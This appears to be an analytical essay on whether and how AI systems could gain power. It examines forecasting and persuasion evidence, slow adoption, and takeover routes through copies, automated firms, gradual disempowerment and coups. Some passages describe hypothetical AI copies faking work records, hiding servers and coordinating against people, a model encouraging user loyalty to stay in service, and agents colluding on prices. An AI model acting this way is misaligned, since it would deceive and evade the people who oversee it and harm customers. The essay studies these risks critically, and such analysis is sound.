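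Ball places most weight on the combination of obstacles. If a system had an even chance of overcoming each of four independent obstacles, it would overcome all four only about 6% of the time. But the obstacles probably aren't independent. A system that can raise the capital may also be good at avoiding oversight. In the extreme case, where it overcomes either all four obstacles or none, its chance of overcoming all four is still 50%. Ball's list is a strong argument against an overnight takeover but a much weaker one against a slow takeover, because experiments and construction mostly need time.

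In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ball suggested that an AI system seeking power would probably behave like a corporation and create a great deal of economic value, because corporations have been the most successful conquerors of modern times. Such a system could still be dangerous. The English East India Company began by buying spices and cloth, and by the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India with an army of around 200,000 men. Ball himself said that an AI company worth $50 trillion would be a very big problem.

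### Forecasting against professionals

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that could show whether human ability is already close to a limit. One is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Their reason is *irreducible error*, the uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. Nobody can predict fair coin flips with better than 50% accuracy in the long run, and they think the best human forecasters are already close to a similar limit on elections.

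Alexander saw no reason for the limit to be exactly at the human level. He gave the example that an observer in 1980 might have taken political pundits for the best possible forecasters, before the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified *superforecasters*, ordinary people with unusually accurate records. Teams of superforecasters did better still. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this was their own point, that human ability isn't fixed by biology and improves with training, data and tools. They added that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't reward huge amounts of fast calculation.

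Forecasters often use the *Brier score* to measure accuracy. For a yes-or-no question it is

$$(p - o)^2$$

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave superforecasters an average of 0.081 and the best language model 0.101. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would draw level in late 2026.

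They did so sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. These included a system from Cassi AI, which came first, and models from xAI and Google DeepMind.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores all come from a single exercise in 2024. The AI systems have kept improving since then, but the human baseline has not changed. The benchmark also covers topics other than geopolitics. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets and others from databases, including economic and financial ones.

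On the market questions, forecasters see the current market price, so they can score well just by repeating it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked how many of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had done better than that. None had, after correcting for the number of tests, and 442 had done worse. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest. Their parity on these questions may therefore be partly due to both staying near the price.

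The forecasting website Metaculus avoids relying on old human scores by having professionals and AI systems ("bots") answer the same new questions. The table gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals, so a positive number would mean the bots had won. The figures come from Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
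| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap in the last row is far too small to distinguish from chance. The best individual professionals are still ahead of the bots. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, although professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Bots did better in another tournament, the Metaculus Cup, where they held five of the top ten places, including first, in late August, according to Robert de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with an AI forecasting company.

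Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held so far, since no result puts AI clearly ahead of a team of professionals. But they made it when the bots were far behind. If human forecasters are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, the bots should now stop gaining. If the bots keep gaining, another few seasons would show a clear lead. The result will mean less if the professionals rely on AI for their own forecasts, because a person who can copy the AI's answer is unlikely to fall far behind it.

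Forecasting would help most with gaining power if it worked for conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A planner needs conditional forecasts to choose between actions, and Dahl's measure of power, M, is the difference between two such forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI now equals or beats the best people at traditional questions, but lists conditional ones among the remaining challenges.

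### Persuading people at their own expense

The other prediction is that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the trials where AI beat debaters and canvassers, participants risked at most a £1 bonus, which they could give to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests like this. They discuss an earlier experiment in which people could give up £20, and note that people often donate to charity anyway.

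The quiz experiment with Claude comes closer to testing the prediction, because people lost money when they accepted a wrong answer. Claude talked them into more wrong answers than paid human persuaders did, but those persuaders weren't trained, and the quiz takers didn't know they were acting against their interests. The prediction therefore remains mostly untested in published research.

### Many users, small gains

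Adoption is easier to measure than persuasion. Generative AI has gained users quickly, but people use it for a small share of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used it, but for 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. A year later, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 55% of adults used it, and workers reported that it saved them time equal to 1.6% of all working hours.

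Time saved doesn't always become output or pay. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in occupations exposed to AI with official records. The workers said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time, but the researchers detected no change in earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects of more than about 2%. A survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries, published in February 2026, found that about 70% of firms used AI. More than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

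Jason Furman, who was chief economist to President Obama, gave a more recent estimate in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026). He estimates that building data centres has so far raised US output by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports, and that the accompanying stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. These are effects of spending on AI, so building data centres that nobody used would give much the same boost. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI itself "debatable and not large".

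Over the same period, METR's time horizons grew more than twentyfold. Some of the difference comes from the lag that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But these studies can't separate slow adoption from poor performance. AI agents still failed Epoch's tests of ordinary office work in the autumn, so some employers may not have used them because they would have done the work badly.

### Three trials of AI tutors

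Education trials show more clearly how much depends on the setting, because researchers randomly assigned who got an AI tutor. Researchers reported results from three of these trials in 2026.

| Setting | How students used it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Eight weeks, led by teachers | Maths scores up 0.26 standard deviations |
| 18 Tennessee middle schools | Available within Khan Academy, seldom used | Small gains, much like those without the AI tutor |
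| A US university, 30 instructors | Available to some sections of a course | Final grades down 0.37 standard deviations |

Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reports a gain of more than a year of typical progress, enough to take a student in the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained most. *One Click Away*, by Philip Oreopoulos and Low, found that students in Tennessee could have asked the tutor for help but mostly didn't. The most surprising result is from *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, where the effect would take a university student in the middle of the class down to about the 36th percentile.

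The trials used different tutors, subjects and ages, so they can't show how much of the contrast is due to teachers. They do show that installing a capable tutor doesn't always produce learning. Students have to do the thinking themselves, and a tool that explains everything can make that easier to avoid. A better model might help, for instance by not giving answers too soon, but it can't make students in Tennessee open the program.

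### A slow start and a high ceiling

A lag is evidence about when AI will have large effects, and only weak evidence about how large they will eventually be. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve:

$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here y is the share of some activity that the technology has taken over after t years, L is the ceiling on that share, k sets the speed, and t₀ is the midpoint, the year the share reaches half its ceiling. Early on, a high ceiling with a late midpoint looks almost the same as a low ceiling with an early one. The table compares two technologies with k = 0.5, one with a ceiling of 10% and a midpoint at year 10, and the other with a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint at year 14.6.

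| Year | Ceiling of 10% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 0.47% | 0.50% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 9.9% | 94% |

Four years of ordinary survey data could not distinguish between these. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes a similar complaint about Narayanan and Kapoor. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they compare AI to electricity, which eventually had an enormous effect, and that they make no claims about what comes after the world they describe.

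A lag gives people time to test systems, write laws and learn from small accidents, but it helps less if capability grows quickly in the meantime. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double ten times in three years and become about a thousand times as long. A ministry that spent those three years preparing for today's AI would have rules written for a much weaker system than the ones in use.

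The average lag also doesn't protect against people who can adopt AI without delay. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts the argument about jobs but worries much more about attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI. For such risks, they argue instead that defenders can use AI too and that governments can invest in making society more resilient. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly defenders act, and many of them work in the kind of organisation that the lag argument describes as slow to adopt AI.

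People also maintain most of the external limits on an AI system, and can remove those limits. A rule that a manager must approve every payment restrains an AI agent only until the company decides that approval takes too long and drops the rule.

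## Could AI gain power without outthinking everyone?

When a company stops requiring approval for its AI agent's actions, the agent gains power without becoming more capable. If enough organisations did the same, AI systems could gain control of a great deal without outwitting anyone. Four arguments about AI risk concern routes to power that don't depend on one superior mind. One starts from the number of copies of an AI that computers could run, and the others start from commercial competition, the gradual handover of work to AI, and leaders who use AI in place of people who might refuse their orders.

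### Three hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the argument from numbers in 2022. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog, imagines an AI system that can do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so the computers that trained it could afterwards run a great many copies:

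$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{operations to train}}{10^{14}\ \text{operations per second to run}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, which is over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky adapted both inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and the result depends entirely on the ratio between them. If better methods let a developer train the same system with 10²⁶ operations, the calculation would give about 32,000 copies, although the developer could run more if it owned more computers than it had used for training, and it might own far more.

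The rest of the argument has four steps:

1. The copies earn money from research, software or trading, and the money pays for more computers and more copies.
2. They cooperate with one another against people. Karnofsky assumes this for the sake of argument.
3. Some of them get property and servers that people can't shut down.
4. From there, they build or take over enough military equipment to defeat everyone else.

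The third step looks weakest. Karnofsky suggests that the copies might recruit people to rent servers for them, or fake their records so that a company believed they were still doing its work. He thinks a huge population could live in a fairly small space, perhaps underground. But 300 million copies would need 3 × 10²² operations per second. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵, so they would need about 30 million of these chips. Nobody could hide that many, because they would draw more than 20 gigawatts, the output of some twenty large nuclear reactors. Three thousand copies would need only 300 chips, which is easy to hide, but 3,000 skilled workers could not defeat humanity.

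Newer chips use less energy, and Karnofsky expects most of the copies to stay in ordinary jobs until they can act together, so they would only have to hide a headquarters. The argument then depends on whether millions of copies working for different owners could agree on a plan without anyone noticing.

He also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few such systems. He finds this more dangerous in some ways, because a single escaped copy could hack or rent other computers and face little competition for them.

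### Automated firms

AI systems could also gain power lawfully. In his essay on intelligence and power, Patel suggests that automated firms will outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", rather than one AI outthinking everyone. *What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025), an earlier essay he developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes how this might work.

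A firm staffed and managed entirely by AI systems could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, as many times as it could pay for the computing. The copies would pass what they learned to a central model acting as chief executive. Big decisions are worth a lot of thought, so Patel imagines Google spending $100 billion a year on running this model. A successful firm could then copy itself, including its working habits, which is very hard for human companies. Rivals that had to hire and train people would fall behind. Patel gives this scenario a 25% chance of being roughly right.

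He doubts that one firm would take over the whole economy. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms grow when organising work internally costs less than buying it on the market. Copies that understood each other perfectly would make internal work very cheap, so firms could become much larger. But a firm needs profits and losses to judge whether its plans are good, and one that grows too large may lose touch with its market.

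AI systems can generate profits without gaining much power themselves, because the profits belong to the shareholders. Richard Trevithick, one of Patel's own examples, invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain built an empire partly because it had many people like him. An AI workforce could likewise make its owners powerful and gain nothing itself.

The owners would have to understand what their firm was doing, though. Patel expects AI managers to know everything about the business and shareholders to know as little as they do now. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, offers some protection by requiring every director to be a human being. But a director who can't follow the business can do little except approve what the managers propose.

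So far nobody has built a fully automated firm that beats human competitors, and the AI-run shop in San Francisco is losing money. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of the next fifteen years, has fully automated firms appear in 2032 as unsuccessful gimmicks with human boards. Later in the decade, in the story, human-run companies that were slow to automate go out of business because they can no longer compete on price. Partial automation is a more believable start, because a firm can cut its costs by automating only the tasks that AI already does well.

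### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence through small improvements in AI, even if no AI system were hostile and no single advance transformed the world. In their account, large institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because institutions need people to keep them going. Employers need workers, who can strike or leave. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Culture needs human writers and audiences, who ignore what they don't like.

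Suppose AI does more and more of this work at a lower price. A company that keeps its human staff loses business, and a country that holds back falls behind its neighbours, so each has a reason to keep replacing people. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to respond to what people want. The changes also reinforce one another. Companies that earn their money through AI can lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-made media can make those laws seem normal. People would therefore find it harder to use politics to correct the economy, or culture to correct politics.

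Kasirzadeh, who co-developed the grades of AI efficacy, calls this kind of catastrophe *accumulative*, as opposed to *decisive*, where AI systems take control in one overwhelming event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an accumulative catastrophe as a series of milder disruptions that weaken society until a critical event brings disaster. It maps one path in which AI takes over most paid work and people can no longer afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met, because the harm doesn't come from any one system that developers could fix.

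It is doubtful that people would lose their power just because their work was no longer needed. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend a lot on them, largely because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these countries still depend on their other citizens, so we haven't seen whether the institutions that protect pensioners would survive without that dependence. Oil states are a closer comparison, since their governments can live off oil revenue instead of taxing people's work. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments survive. But Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has stayed one. This suggests that strong institutions can last even when a government doesn't need to tax people's work, at least while it still needs people to staff its offices and army.

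*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Progress could be interrupted if mass unemployment caused a political revolt or a collapse in spending, since either could cut off the money for better AI. One reader of Patel's essay on automated firms similarly argued that a company that replaces an engineer also removes a customer from the economy. Demand could still come from wealthy owners, governments and other automated firms, so lost customers alone would not necessarily stop AI progress.

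### A coup with fewer people

In March 1920, troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, a general strike shut down transport and power, and he gave up within a week. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because a leader with AI systems that did the same work would need far fewer soldiers and officials.

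A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose an illegal order needs 20 officers to carry it out, and each independently obeys with a probability of 90%. The chance that all 20 obey is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of the officers, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or 59%. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. The assumption that the AI always obeys matters even more. If the model refused illegal orders, all its copies would probably refuse, and the same replacement would make the coup much harder. The risk of a coup therefore depends heavily on who decides what the model will refuse, and on whether one person can change it.

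Davidson and colleagues consider heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies the most likely plotters, even in established democracies. They describe three risk factors. A leader could openly make an AI workforce loyal only to himself. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a system that other people then use. Or a small group could have sole access to abilities that nobody else can match, such as designing new weapons.

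This route still needs strong capabilities. *AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's summary of its report, specifies systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. The least supported step is the replacement of people with AI. Armies would have to let AI take over work that includes patrolling streets and guarding prisoners, without keeping a way for people to refuse. The gradual handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe would help a plotter, because a general strike would no longer stop much if AI already ran the offices and power stations.

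Someone who used AI to seize power might not keep it. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a person attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it. An AI system with its own goals could then take power for itself.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and make public tenders "100% incorruptible". In a video shown to parliament, Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress, said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Diella had started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services.

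Diella has no legal powers of its own. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, and that the president's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella. The decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella played a real part in decisions.

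Diella was meant to have a limited role. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*, the system would help to draft the terms of tenders, set price limits and check bidders' documents, with a human expert reviewing its recommendations at every stage. Accounts differ on how far this has gone. Charter97 cites an analysis by experts from the German Council on Foreign Relations, who thought Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. But in August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described help with evaluating tenders as something Rama promised for the future. The new features he presented that October were for people using e-Albania, according to JavaNews.al's *Risitë e Diellës në e-Albania, Rama prezanton shërbimet e reja digjitale* (2026).

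Diella's title did have an effect. Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* reports that the opposition appealed to the Constitutional Court. Opposition members also walked out when the video played. Artan Fuga, a communications professor quoted by DW, said that the opposition ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy. If he is right, it was Rama who gained. A better language model would have made little difference, because the attention came from the title.

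The agency that built Diella has had more opportunity to influence contracts than the "minister" has. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. The charges concern people, but they also show a weakness in the plan, because whoever controlled the software that ranked bids could favour a bidder, and the losers would find this harder to prove.

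### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o gained influence through its users' affection. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Although the new model was far more capable, thousands of users protested, and some described losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that paying customers could have the old model back.

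In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. One reason it gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. Users campaigned again, with petitions and the hashtag #keep4o, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

The first campaign shows that a model can get people to act on its behalf through a fairly narrow skill, being pleasant to talk to. As far as anyone knows, GPT-4o had no plan to stay in service, so it was not exercising power, but a model that did want to stay in service could encourage users' loyalty on purpose. The second campaign failed, probably because losing so few users would cost OpenAI little.

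### Can people take the power back?

Both cases support an obvious objection to all four routes. People, not AI systems, legally own property and hold office, so they can withdraw whatever an AI system has been using, just as Rama could end Diella's role at any time.

The right to switch a system off gives people less control once they can't manage without it. Suppose a benefits office receives 4,000 claims a day, and its 200 employees handle 20 each. It brings in an AI system and keeps ten people to supervise. The office is still allowed to turn the system off, but the ten could then handle only 200 claims a day, or 5% of the total. To be able to manage without the system, the office would have to keep more trained staff than it needed from day to day, and a manager under pressure to save money would want to cut those jobs.

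People also need to know when to use that right, which is difficult if they depend on the same system for information. Legal ownership also does not protect against a coup staged by the owner.

### Do copies work together?

Karnofsky's and Patel's arguments both depend on AI copies cooperating well, and human organisations put much of their effort into getting people to cooperate. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI agents work together by comparing single agents with teams in 180 configurations. On financial analysis, which agents can split into separate parts, teams with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70%.

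Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choices. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. The copies had no manager and claimed tasks by leaving files for one another. After about two weeks and $20,000 of computing, they had written a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system's kernel. But when they first tried to compile Linux, all 16 found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini had to redesign the tests so that the copies would work on different bugs.

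Both results are old for this field, and newer models may coordinate better. In both, the agents worked openly on an assigned task. Cooperating secretly against people would be much harder, because the copies would have no tests to check their progress and would need to avoid detection.

AI systems can sometimes cooperate without secret messages, however. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market. The agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. This was easy because each could see the others' prices. The result is weak evidence that AI systems could organise a revolt, but good evidence that they can harm customers together without anyone planning it. Automated firms might do this on a large scale.

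### AI systems as rivals

If many companies and governments have AI systems of similar strength, the systems might keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power won't help people if AI systems all have different goals from ours and are willing to coordinate against us. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of AI systems compared with that of humans. This assumes rival systems would side with each other rather than with their owners. They might, if similar training gave them similar goals, but we can't tell from the evidence on teamwork.

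Rivalry is probably a better defence against a coup. A would-be dictator with the only advanced AI in the country is in a much stronger position than one whose parliament, courts and opponents have equally good systems. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat exclusive access as a risk factor.

Competition helps much less against the other two routes, because it drives them. An AI-run company that faces ten AI-run rivals can't easily overcharge its customers, but all eleven companies have a reason to replace their staff with AI. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario doesn't require any one system to dominate, so preventing domination would not stop it.

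### What each route requires

| Route | What AI must be able to do | Kind of catastrophe | A sign that it is under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Nearly all remote work, at a human level | Decisive | Copies with different owners cooperate against instructions, or control servers that nobody authorised |
| Competition | Broad ability to run a whole firm; narrow skills to automate parts of it | Accumulative | Automated firms win customers without subsidies, and their boards stop overruling them |
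| Delegation | Reliable narrow skills in enough jobs | Accumulative | Organisations can no longer work with their AI switched off |
| Human sponsors | Expert skill in a few fields, and reliable obedience | Decisive | One leader can change the instructions of systems that have replaced soldiers or officials |

Delegation requires the least capability from any single system. One program could assess tax returns, another could schedule hospital staff and a third could write the news, and none would need to be able to do the others' work. They would need to be reliable, though, and current agents often aren't. The other routes to power require more breadth or expertise, but none requires a system that outthinks everyone at everything.

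The decisive routes would produce clearer signs, such as a server that nobody authorised, but those signs might come very late. The accumulative routes produce statistics with many possible causes. For instance, the share of American national income that goes to workers fell in the 2000s, long before language models could have affected it. Regular checks of how much staff can do with the AI switched off would give better evidence. If that amount fell every year, the organisation's legal right to withdraw the system's authority would be getting harder to use.
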